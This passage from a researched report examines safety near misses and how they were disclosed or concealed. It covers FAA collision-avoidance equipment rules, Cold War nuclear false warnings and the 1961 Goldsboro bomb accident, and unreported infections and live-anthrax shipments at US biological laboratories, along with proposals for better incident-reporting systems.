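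Adding new equipment is taking much longer. Aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and can show pilots nearby aircraft. In 2008, the NTSB urged the FAA to require both. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to start writing a rule for ADS-B In, then repealed the instruction in 2018. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA repeated that its existing requirements were adequate.

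NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy has said the pilots would have avoided the collision if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). An FAA official supported a requirement at the hearing, but the agency did not then commit to one. Shepardson's *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reported that the NTSB had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses and that the FAA had still not agreed to require ADS-B In.

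On 7 December 2026 congressional negotiators announced a final text of the ROTOR Act, which would force the FAA to do so. Congress had not yet passed it. IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) gives the deadline for fitting the equipment as 31 December 2031, nearly 24 years after the NTSB's original request. The bill would also narrow an exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position. Routine and training flights would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The Black Hawk was not broadcasting on the night of the collision, but the NTSB concluded that this made no difference, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no receiver.

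Changes to how data is handled have been more tentative. The FAA announced in December 2025 that it would replace its separate safety management systems with a single one, and the ROTOR Act would create an expert panel to evaluate it. The NTSB also asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly tell everyone involved in one. The Army made a smaller change that directly addresses the problem of unread reports. Its database now sends each report to the safety officer of the unit concerned, who has to respond.

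*National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) describes a November report that called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic Reagan National can handle.

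## Nuclear forces: false attack warnings and a bomb accident, 1961–1983

Near misses with nuclear weapons have included false warnings of attack and accidents to the weapons. During the Cold War, no independent board like the NTSB investigated them. The armed forces mostly investigated themselves and kept their findings secret, so the public depended on leaks, inquiries by legislators and, much later, the release of old documents.

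| Event | What became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber crash at Goldsboro, January 1961 | The crash | Within a day |
| False warning, 9 November 1979 | Newspaper reports | 2 days |
| False warnings, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Newspaper reports | Days |
| The same warnings | A Senate inquiry | 4 months |
| Soviet false alarm, September 1983 | A general's memoirs | Until the 1990s |
| False warning, 28 May 1980 | That it had happened | 32 years |
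| Able Archer exercise, November 1983 | A US intelligence review | 32 years |
| Goldsboro again | An engineer's memo on the bombs' safety devices | 52 years |

### How the United States checked a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, described how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars tracked the missile, so each kind of sensor could check the other. The data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers passed warnings to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Missiles from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and those from submarines could take less. For submarine missiles,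 the sensors also sent their data directly to all the command centres.

If the data looked threatening, officers could hold three kinds of conference call, each more serious than the last. Duty officers compared their screens in a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, who could order steps to protect their forces, such as preparing aircraft to take off. A missile attack conference would include the president, but nobody had called one by the time the senators reported.

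At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon connected William Odom, a White House military aide, to a threat assessment conference. A West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land off Oregon. In a memo he wrote that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He thought the rules required the Pentagon duty officer to start a more urgent call that included the defense secretary. The officer held back because a second radar had not confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The first radar had picked up a piece of rocket falling out of orbit. The officer was right, but in a real attack the same decision would have used up minutes that commanders needed.

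### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Officers saw as many as 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a secret memo, filed at the White House as an attachment to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD ruled out an attack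 eight minutes after the test data appeared.

By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Sources disagree about the bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that nuclear bomber crews went to their planes, while Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but his account dates from the same month as the false alarm, and Carter could have checked it.

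NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack when the simulation crossed onto the live display. Four months of investigation did not establish how. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the popular version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

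Before the alarm, NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on the live system. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer but had not received one because of a lack of funds. After the alarm, the Pentagon prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned, and Brown assured Carter that this had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence.

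It happened twice more within four months. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer processed a simulated target as real on 5 March 1980. The next day, staff at a satellite station in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent out test data as real. A general was supervising each test, and NORAD had notified all the users before the second one. They recognised the errors at once and no forces reacted. The new precautions had made such errors much less dangerous, though they had not prevented them.

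### How the news got out

The November alarm leaked almost immediately, and Pentagon officials briefed reporters the next day. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) reports that they said the alarm had not been urgent enough to tell top leaders.

That assurance alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. On 14 November he sent Carter a private message about the danger of such errors, and complained that, according to reports, nobody had told Carter or the defense secretary. The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". But Carter agreed with Brezhnev on the central point. *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of historical documents, records his note on Brown's memo: "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately." Another White House official complained that it was impossible to tell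 from the memo what had happened.

Some officials worried more about publicity than about the computers. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom argued for a sharp reply, partly because a Soviet campaign might win public support for "a major investigation". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. He wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

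### June 1980: a faulty chip

The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The timings below come from the senators' account and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Brown wrote for Carter four days later.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200. NORAD says it sees none |
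| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. The screen soon clears and the crews shut the engines down but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200. Its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed. The officer calls a threat assessment conference |
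| Before 32 | NORAD confirms that there is no attack. The Pacific commander's emergency aircraft takes off anyway |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warnings. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a filler message to check that the lines worked. The message used the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

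Officers at the command centres realised within minutes that the warning was false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different centres were shown different attacks. The Pentagon officer called the second conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered precautions, so an aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had ruled out an attack.

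On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. Software added after the first alarm to catch a repeat did not catch this one immediately. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes.

A well-known story probably dates from the first of these nights. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits the June date better, and the chip produced numbers like 2,200, though not like 250.

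The day after the Washington Post published the story, Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". He promised that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but wanted it to make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". On 20 June the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Hart and Goldwater to investigate, and in October they published an unclassified report. The same faulty equipment had also produced a six-second false display on 28 May, six days before the false warning of 3 June. Nobody reacted to the earlier display, but NORAD began looking for the cause. It did not become public until 2012.

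### What the Senate counted

The senators published figures for 18 months of conferences.

| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |
| Total | 3,703 | 147 |

Officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day and discussed a possible threat to North America about every four days. Four events each led to a threat assessment conference: the falling rocket, the simulated attack, the first chip failure, and a Soviet training exercise in March 1980 in which one of four missiles looked as if it might be heading for the United States.

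Most of the 3,703 conferences were not near misses. Satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also detect other sources of heat, and officers held some conferences because they had moved or adjusted a sensor. The count also leaves out false data generated by computers or communications equipment, which mattered most in 1979 and 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no record of such incidents before June 1980.

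Later official statements were vaguer. Bowsher, the head of Congress's audit office, acknowledged in public testimony that false events "have not stopped" but gave no number (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985). A House committee had asked for quarterly reports on modernising the warning computers. The Pentagon had called that "a little much", and Bowsher found no evidence that it had sent any reports.

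### Quick repairs and slow ones

NORAD and SAC corrected the immediate faults within months:

- NORAD gave the filler message a different format, with no space for a number of missiles.
- It added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them.
- It installed a screen that showed its staff what the other centres were receiving, and an alarm for whenever a real warning went out.
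- SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting crews.

NORAD also got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Officials approved it in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and it began operating in September 1980. It is hard to know how much publicity helped. NORAD's own investigators had recommended the centre by March, before the chip failed. But NORAD had wanted something similar before the first alarm, and got the money only after that alarm had embarrassed the government.

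The larger problem was NORAD's computers. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use a standard military model that was not designed to process warnings as they arrived. In 1978, a year before the simulated attack, GAO, the congressional audit office, recommended replacing the whole system. In 1985 the Pentagon expected new computers in 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of work on five modernisation programmes, no phase of any programme was operational. The false alarms had drawn attention to a chip and a test procedure, which engineers could fix without rebuilding the system.

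### Autumn 1983: two scares the public did not hear about

In June 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American false alarm could set off a Soviet one, as each side saw the other preparing. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had a system as secure as the American one. Three years later, the Soviet system gave a lieutenant colonel a false warning of an American missile attack.

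Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had not been certain. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

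Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his log. Soviet engineers later made the system compare its sightings with those of a satellite in a different orbit, the kind of cross-check that had helped the Americans in 1979 and 1980. The public learned about the alarm in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, from the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces. Until then, nobody outside the Soviet armed forces had been able to ask whether the repair was good enough.

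The second scare came from how the Soviet Union interpreted a NATO exercise. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, in which its headquarters practised the steps for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union flew extra intelligence missions and raised the readiness of air units in East Germany and Poland. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, recalling photographs of armed Soviet fighters on alert at an East German base. Perroots advised against raising the American alert level in response, so the two sides did not start reacting to each other.

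American analysts disagreed about how much danger there had been. A 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not perceived a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers with access to secret files, concluded in a 109-page review that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board thought the officers in Europe had made the right decision, but without knowing how alarmed the Soviet side might be.

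That review was also secret. The National Security Archive obtained it after a 12-year effort, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Accounts by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain, had made the scare public by about 1990, but readers could not compare those accounts with the American evidence.

Able Archer did not lead to a fix as specific as a new message format. Some historians credit it with softening President Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union from early 1984. Reagan was also running for re-election that year and had other reasons to want talks, so its influence is hard to isolate.

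### Goldsboro, 1961: the switch that held

Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. The Air Force could not hide the crash, but it assured the public that the bombs had been unarmed and that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons and carried several devices meant to let it explode only after a deliberate release. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled out one bomb's arming rods, as a real drop would have. The bomb's timer ran, its batteries came on and its parachute opened. When it landed, a sensor in the nose sent a firing signal. A low-voltage switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe", and the bomb did not explode.

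The other bomb's parachute failed to open, and it broke up in a muddy field. Searchers found its switch in the "arm" position. Engineers later concluded that the impact had moved the indicator without arming the bomb, and that other steps in the arming sequence were incomplete.

The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in the 1960s that five of six safety devices had failed and a single switch had prevented an explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, corrected him in a memo, writing that there had been four devices and that three had failed to protect the bomb. Jones agreed with Lapp about the single switch. He thought it credible that a short circuit could have armed the bomb as the plane broke up, and he judged the design inadequate for aircraft that routinely flew with live weapons. The journalist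 Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian published it in September 2013.

Lapp's readers had therefore known the most important claim for half a century. But they had no confirmation from someone who knew the design, and without it the Air Force's assurance was hard to challenge.

Engineers at the laboratories took such accidents seriously, and by the early 1970s Sandia had developed a safer design. A "strong link" keeps electricity away from the detonators unless it receives a distinctive signal that a short circuit or fire is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the detonators need that is designed to fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the strong link can fail. The first bomb with these features entered service in 1977.

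Fitting the safety devices to older weapons took much longer. Sandia managers formally warned the government about those weapons in 1974, and one manager, Bob Peurifoy, pressed for years to have them modified or retired. The armed forces were reluctant to spend money on weapons that they considered safe and expected to replace. Peurifoy could not take the dispute to the public because it was classified. In 1990 the Washington Post reported concerns about a nuclear missile carried by bombers on alert, and within weeks Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it off those aircraft. That December, an expert panel working for Congress called for wider safety improvements, much as Sandia had been doing for 16 years.

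### Luck or working safeguards

Official accounts of the false warnings emphasised that people had caught the computer errors. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, suggested telling the public that there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater, who criticised much about the system, agreed that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. Starting bomber engines protected the aircraft and did not send them to attack. Bowsher, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

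In a 2017 article, *On the Brink—Really?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed 37 alleged close calls and attributed the absence of nuclear use since 1945 to human prudence and effective controls. Patricia Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases in the Chatham House study *Too Close for Comfort* (2014). They found that avoiding disaster had sometimes depended on one person's judgement, occasionally against the rules, and doubted that the world could count on this indefinitely. Both reviews could draw only on events that had not led to nuclear war.

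According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same false alerts could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also thought officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting that the system was badly designed. If the chip had failed during the Soviet launch in March 1980, officers would have seen a false attack on their screens while their sensors were tracking real missiles.

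The number of safeguards that remained is a better way to compare these cases than how "close" they came to war. In June 1980 the screens showed an attack that the sensors had not detected, and the officers trusted the sensors. Nobody had called the conference that would bring in the president, who alone could order an attack. Petrov had no power to launch anything either. His superiors, the ground radars and the Soviet leadership were all further checks against war, though there were only minutes to act and relations with Washington were far worse than in 1979.

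Those safeguards were not fully independent, because an early mistake could mislead everyone further up. If Gates's account is right, Brzezinski believed for several minutes that an all-out attack had begun, though officers at the command centres already doubted it, and he was about to tell the president. In the late 1970s, American war plans began to include an option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought this weakened the older practice of first confirming that the attack was real.

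At Goldsboro, the only safeguard left on the first bomb was a single switch, and it was not a strong one. The switch worked, as defenders of the safety system say, but Jones objected that the aircraft's break-up could have defeated it too, and nothing in the design prevented that.

In 1968 the Pentagon began requiring that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident be less than one in a million. Sandia's weapons engineers could cite this standard when they complained that nobody could show the older bombs met it. NORAD could not have calculated a similar probability for its computers in 1980, because it had not been recording their failures.

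## Biological laboratories: unreported infections and unnoticed live anthrax

US laboratories must report accidents to the government if they work with select agents, which are especially dangerous germs and toxins such as anthrax and plague. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulate this work through the Federal Select Agent Program, which they run jointly. In 2006, Texas A&M University broke the reporting rule by not disclosing a worker's infection. Staff at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, did not report that they were shipping live anthrax because they thought it was dead.

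### Texas A&M: a year of silence

On 9 February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M helped colleagues turn Brucella, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, into a fine mist for an experiment. She had a doctorate, ran another laboratory and knew how to operate the aerosol chamber, but she normally worked with tuberculosis, and nobody had trained or authorised her to work with Brucella. GAO, which investigated the case for Congress, reported that the bacteria entered her body through her eyes while she was cleaning the chamber in loose-fitting glasses, which were adequate for tuberculosis. She developed brucellosis, which often resembles flu but can attack the nervous system or the heart.

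| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 February 2006 | The bacteria infect the researcher |
| 22 February | CDC inspectors make a routine visit and notice nothing |
| Late March or later | She falls ill, and her doctor thinks she has flu |
| 16 April | A state laboratory confirms brucellosis. She tells the university, which does not tell the CDC |
| November | GAO asks university officials about exposures, and they mention none |
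| April 2007 | An outside group finds out, and the university reports the infection. The CDC stops its Brucella and aerosol work |
| 30 June | The CDC stops all its work with select agents |
| February 2008 | The university agrees to pay $1 million |

The CDC's inspectors had little chance of catching the problem. The university had not told the CDC that it was spraying Brucella, so the inspectors had no reason to check the training or safety plans for that work.

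GAO's staff had a better chance to discover the infection in November 2006, when they met all the key officials who knew about it and asked whether any worker had been in contact with a select agent. None of them mentioned it. The university's biosafety officer later gave GAO an investigation report dated June 2006 that discussed events from 2007. The university never explained the discrepancy.

The Sunshine Project, a small Texas group that monitored biodefence research, discovered the infection in university records it had requested for another purpose. It demanded more records, and the university then reported the case to the CDC, about a year late.

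The CDC sent 18 investigators that July. According to *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, they found that unapproved people had had access to select agents at least seven times and that three vials were missing. The CDC had also learned that several workers had raised levels of antibodies to Coxiella burnetii, the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported this either.

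University officials said they had believed that only confirmed illnesses were reportable. That might explain their silence about Q fever, but not about the brucellosis, which a state laboratory had confirmed.

The Q fever cases revealed an ambiguity in the rule. Antibodies show that someone has been exposed to a germ, but not when or where. One of the workers had previously worked in a Chinese laboratory where the bacterium was present, and another claimed to have been exposed many years earlier. CDC officials still thought the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. The university reported every raised antibody level for a while, then told the CDC that an exposure should count only if symptoms followed, and stopped reporting them. Because only about half of people infected with Q fever become ill, this definition would exclude about half of infections and every near miss. The CDC objected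 that waiting for symptoms could endanger workers' lives, and began writing clearer guidance.

The government had found more than a dozen violations and could have fined the university up to $500,000 for each, or more than $6 million in total. The $1 million it accepted was about 0.2% of the university's annual research spending. Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, doubted that the money would deter anyone. In CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008), he called publicity the greater penalty. But GAO lists fear of publicity among the reasons institutions hide accidents.

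The infection harmed the researcher and was a near miss for the people around her. She carried on with her normal life for much of the time before her diagnosis, and no safeguard protected her contacts. They were lucky that brucellosis rarely passes from one person to another. GAO pointed out that other germs in such laboratories, including SARS and tuberculosis, spread through coughing.

### 2014: the CDC's own accidents

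The CDC also runs laboratories, and in 2014 two of them had serious accidents. In January a CDC flu laboratory accidentally contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a far more dangerous strain, and in March it sent the sample to a USDA poultry laboratory, where chickens died unexpectedly. On 23 May the USDA scientists told the CDC flu laboratory about the contamination, but the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, did not hear of it until 9 July, nearly seven weeks later. The agency made the accident public two days later.

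In June another CDC laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them, then gave samples to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live anthrax. Staff had put some of the treated material on culture plates to see whether anything grew. They checked after 24 hours, saw no growth and released the samples. The plates happened to stay in the incubator, and on 13 June someone noticed bacteria growing on them. Dozens of employees took antibiotics as a precaution, and none fell ill. If staff had thrown the plates away after the first check, the CDC might never have known that some bacteria had survived the treatment.

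Frieden set up internal and external advisory groups on laboratory safety. Muoio (2016), in *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015*, quotes him admitting that "the culture of laboratory safety needs to improve". But better reporting would not have made the chemical treatment more reliable. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* suggests that a research programme testing different ways of killing anthrax might have prevented the June accident, and notes that the United States still had no such programme.

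### Dugway: live anthrax labelled as dead

The Army had been making a similar mistake for much longer. Its laboratory at Dugway grew anthrax, irradiated it and sent the supposedly dead spores to other laboratories, which used them to develop and check tests for anthrax. On 22 May 2015 a Maryland company told the CDC that it had grown live anthrax from one of these samples.

A Pentagon review that July found Dugway had sent live spores to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries over 12 years. The count later passed 190 as investigators traced recipients who had shared their samples. The concentrations were low and nobody fell ill, but 22 people at a US air base in South Korea received precautionary treatment.

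The irradiation failed first. Each unit of radiation kills a roughly constant proportion of the spores, so the number of survivors depends on how many there were at the start. A dose that leaves one spore in a billion alive would almost certainly sterilise a tube of a million spores, but would leave about ten survivors in a tube of ten billion. Dugway produced anthrax in large quantities, and the reviewers found that military laboratories had no validated standard for how much radiation a batch needed.

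Dugway's tests then failed to detect the spores that survived irradiation. Staff tried to grow spores from a small sample of each batch. If ten live spores are scattered through a tube and staff test 5% of the liquid, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Testing soon after irradiation made a miss more likely, because damaged spores can take time to recover. Investigators retested 33 batches that Dugway still had in stock and found live spores in 17.

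A reporting requirement could not have revealed these shipments while everyone involved believed the spores were dead. Dugway's test results appeared to prove it, and most recipients had no reason to try growing the samples themselves. The error would stay hidden unless someone used a better test or a recipient repeated the old one.

News of similar failures might still have led Dugway to question its method. In 2016 congressional auditors counted 21 cases since 2003 in which laboratories had not completely killed a germ, only 10 of which the Select Agent Program had initially identified. But Dugway kept shipping for 11 months after the CDC's anthrax accident made national news in June 2014, so publicity alone was not enough.

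Since a rule change in 2017, laboratories have had to validate their method of killing a select agent, test that it worked and certify the result before treating the material as harmless. If a recipient finds the agent still alive, the laboratory that sent it has to investigate and tell the regulators.

### What discourages laboratory workers from reporting

The researcher at Texas A&M reported her infection, but her employer did not pass the report on. Many accidents may never be reported to the employer at all. In January 2020 Manheim sent a questionnaire to the email list of ABSA International, an association of biosafety specialists. Its 19 main questions covered how institutions record accidents, who receives the reports, and what might make workers more or less likely to report accidents.

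Sixty biosafety officers took part. Together they worked with more than 5,000 laboratory staff, and 41 of the officers oversaw at least one laboratory at biosafety level 3. This level, the second highest of four, is for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled.

Of the 60 officers, 49 (82%) thought that something discouraged workers from reporting. They could choose several reasons:

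- 29 chose loss of funding;
- 25 chose loss of a job;
- 25 chose the difficulty of reporting;
- 24 chose social pressure.

Also, 82% thought workers understood that reporting was important for their own safety, so more training on why it matters may not help much. One officer wrote that a less punitive culture had encouraged reporting, although workers still feared for their jobs.

Only two officers said the law required them to keep records of near misses, while 33 described this as internal policy and 16 as good practice. One officer estimated that far fewer than 5% of near misses at their institution were reported, but perhaps more than 95% of those involving select agents. Of the officers, 63% said that reports did not usually leave the institution.

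The 82% is the share of officers who believed that disincentives to reporting exist, not the share of accidents that go unreported. The officers were also describing other people's motives. Manheim puts the response rate at about 8.7% and could not tell whether respondents were unusually candid or unusually proud of their laboratories. Nobody listed a laboratory at level 4, the highest. The only two officers with more than 100 people in level 3 laboratories left the level 4 question blank, perhaps on purpose, because there are so few level 4 laboratories that an answer could have identified them.

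### GAO's advice, mostly not taken

GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010) describes the deaths of two microbiologists in 2000 after they caught *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis, at work. Investigators looked for similar cases and found 14 infections that laboratories had not reported, eight of them fatal. GAO argued that the two microbiologists might not have died if other laboratories had known about those cases.

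GAO studied reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and veterans' hospitals, including the one NASA runs for pilots. It then advised Congress on a reporting system for all biological laboratories, which two bills had already proposed. GAO thought reporting should be voluntary, and that every worker should be able to report hazards, near misses and minor accidents in their own words. It also thought the system should protect the identity of anyone who reports, and that a central body should circulate the lessons.

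GAO also recommended three changes to the existing select agent system: a lower threshold for reports, limited immunity for people who make them, and wider sharing of what the regulators learn. The health department, which includes the CDC, disagreed with two and partly agreed with the other. USDA agreed with all three.

The United States has not created a national system for reporting laboratory incidents. In 2017 *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* called for one modelled on aviation's. It warned that momentum seemed to be fading, because new guidance from the White House science office had not dealt with the lack of data. It also noted that many institutions were reluctant to share what data they had. Six years later, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, there was still no anonymous, voluntary and non-punitive system, even for select agents. *Trust,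 but Verify* renewed the call for a national system in June 2025, though by then some universities had set up their own.

GAO's design would not have helped much at Dugway. At Texas A&M, it might have given the researcher, or a colleague who knew about the Q fever tests, a way to alert other laboratories without going through university officials.

### What US laboratories must report

Under the rules in force in 2026, a laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. The Federal Select Agent Program defines a release as an event that exposes a worker or lets the agent escape its primary containment, such as a sealed safety cabinet. A spill on the laboratory floor can therefore count even if nobody becomes ill, whereas most US industries have to report only severe harm. But a laboratory does not have to tell regulators if a worker nearly drops a vial or a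 faulty cabinet almost lets an agent escape.

The rules also cover only listed germs and toxins. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. Laboratories that work only with HIV, tuberculosis or typhoid are outside the system, although other duties, such as those for research on recombinant DNA, may apply to them. Canada's law is broader, but *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* notes that no other country has a comparable national system to check Canada's results against.

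US laboratories reported 158 releases in 2020, 134 of which involved exposures at work, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). These are reports of possible exposure, most of which did not lead to illness.

The public can now see more of this than before. In 2007 the government refused to release accident reports under the freedom of information law, citing the risk of terrorism. The Associated Press obtained them anyway and counted more than 100 accidents and missing shipments since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing*. One report described a worker who used tweezers to clean up broken vials of a dangerous encephalitis virus while wearing only a laboratory coat and gloves.

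The programme has published annual statistics since its report for 2015. Its figures for 2024, released in September 2025, were still the latest on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page in July 2026.

People who don't trust their employer can make confidential reports about select agents to the inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments. The programme's annual report mentions one such report in 2024, whereas NASA receives more than 10,000 a month from aviation. Aviation is much larger, but the two services also have different purposes. The inspectors general pass reports to the regulators to find out whether someone broke the rules, so a worker who admits a mistake may start an investigation.

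### Are laboratories already safe enough?

Some biosafety specialists think the recorded figures are reassuring. CDC officials reviewed every report of theft, loss or release from 2004 to 2010 and found 11 infections, none fatal and none passed on to anyone else. About 10,000 people a year had approval to work with select agents, so the infection rate was about 1.6 per 10,000 workers a year. CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) compares this rate with 15.9 to 22.3 work-related illnesses per 10,000 workers in other scientific research.

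The later record is also good. The Federal Select Agent Program knows of no worker deaths and no illnesses among the public from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since 2003. Infections that put someone in hospital are hard to hide for long, so the true number of severe cases is probably low too.

However, the rate of 1.6 is based on everyone with approval, which GAO explains included maintenance, security and computer staff, so the rate among people who handled the germs must have been higher. The comparison with other research is also uneven, because that figure covers work-related illnesses of all kinds, while the laboratory figure covers only infections with select agents.

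The count of infections depends on what laboratories report. They filed 16 reports in 2004 and 269 in 2010. CDC officials attributed the increase mainly to better outreach and to guidance issued in 2008, which implies that many earlier events had gone unreported. None of the 11 infections was Q fever, even though CDC officials believed that workers at Texas A&M had encountered the bacterium that causes it. Counting only recognised infections leaves out people whose only evidence of infection is a blood test.

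Surveys elsewhere have found accidents missing from official records. In Brazil, *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared workers' answers with formal accident reports and found no report for 13 of 29 accidents. The sample was small and included falls and burns as well as contact with biological material. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* cites an anonymous Belgian survey that led to an estimate of about 1,000 possible biological accidents a year, mostly outside high-containment laboratories.

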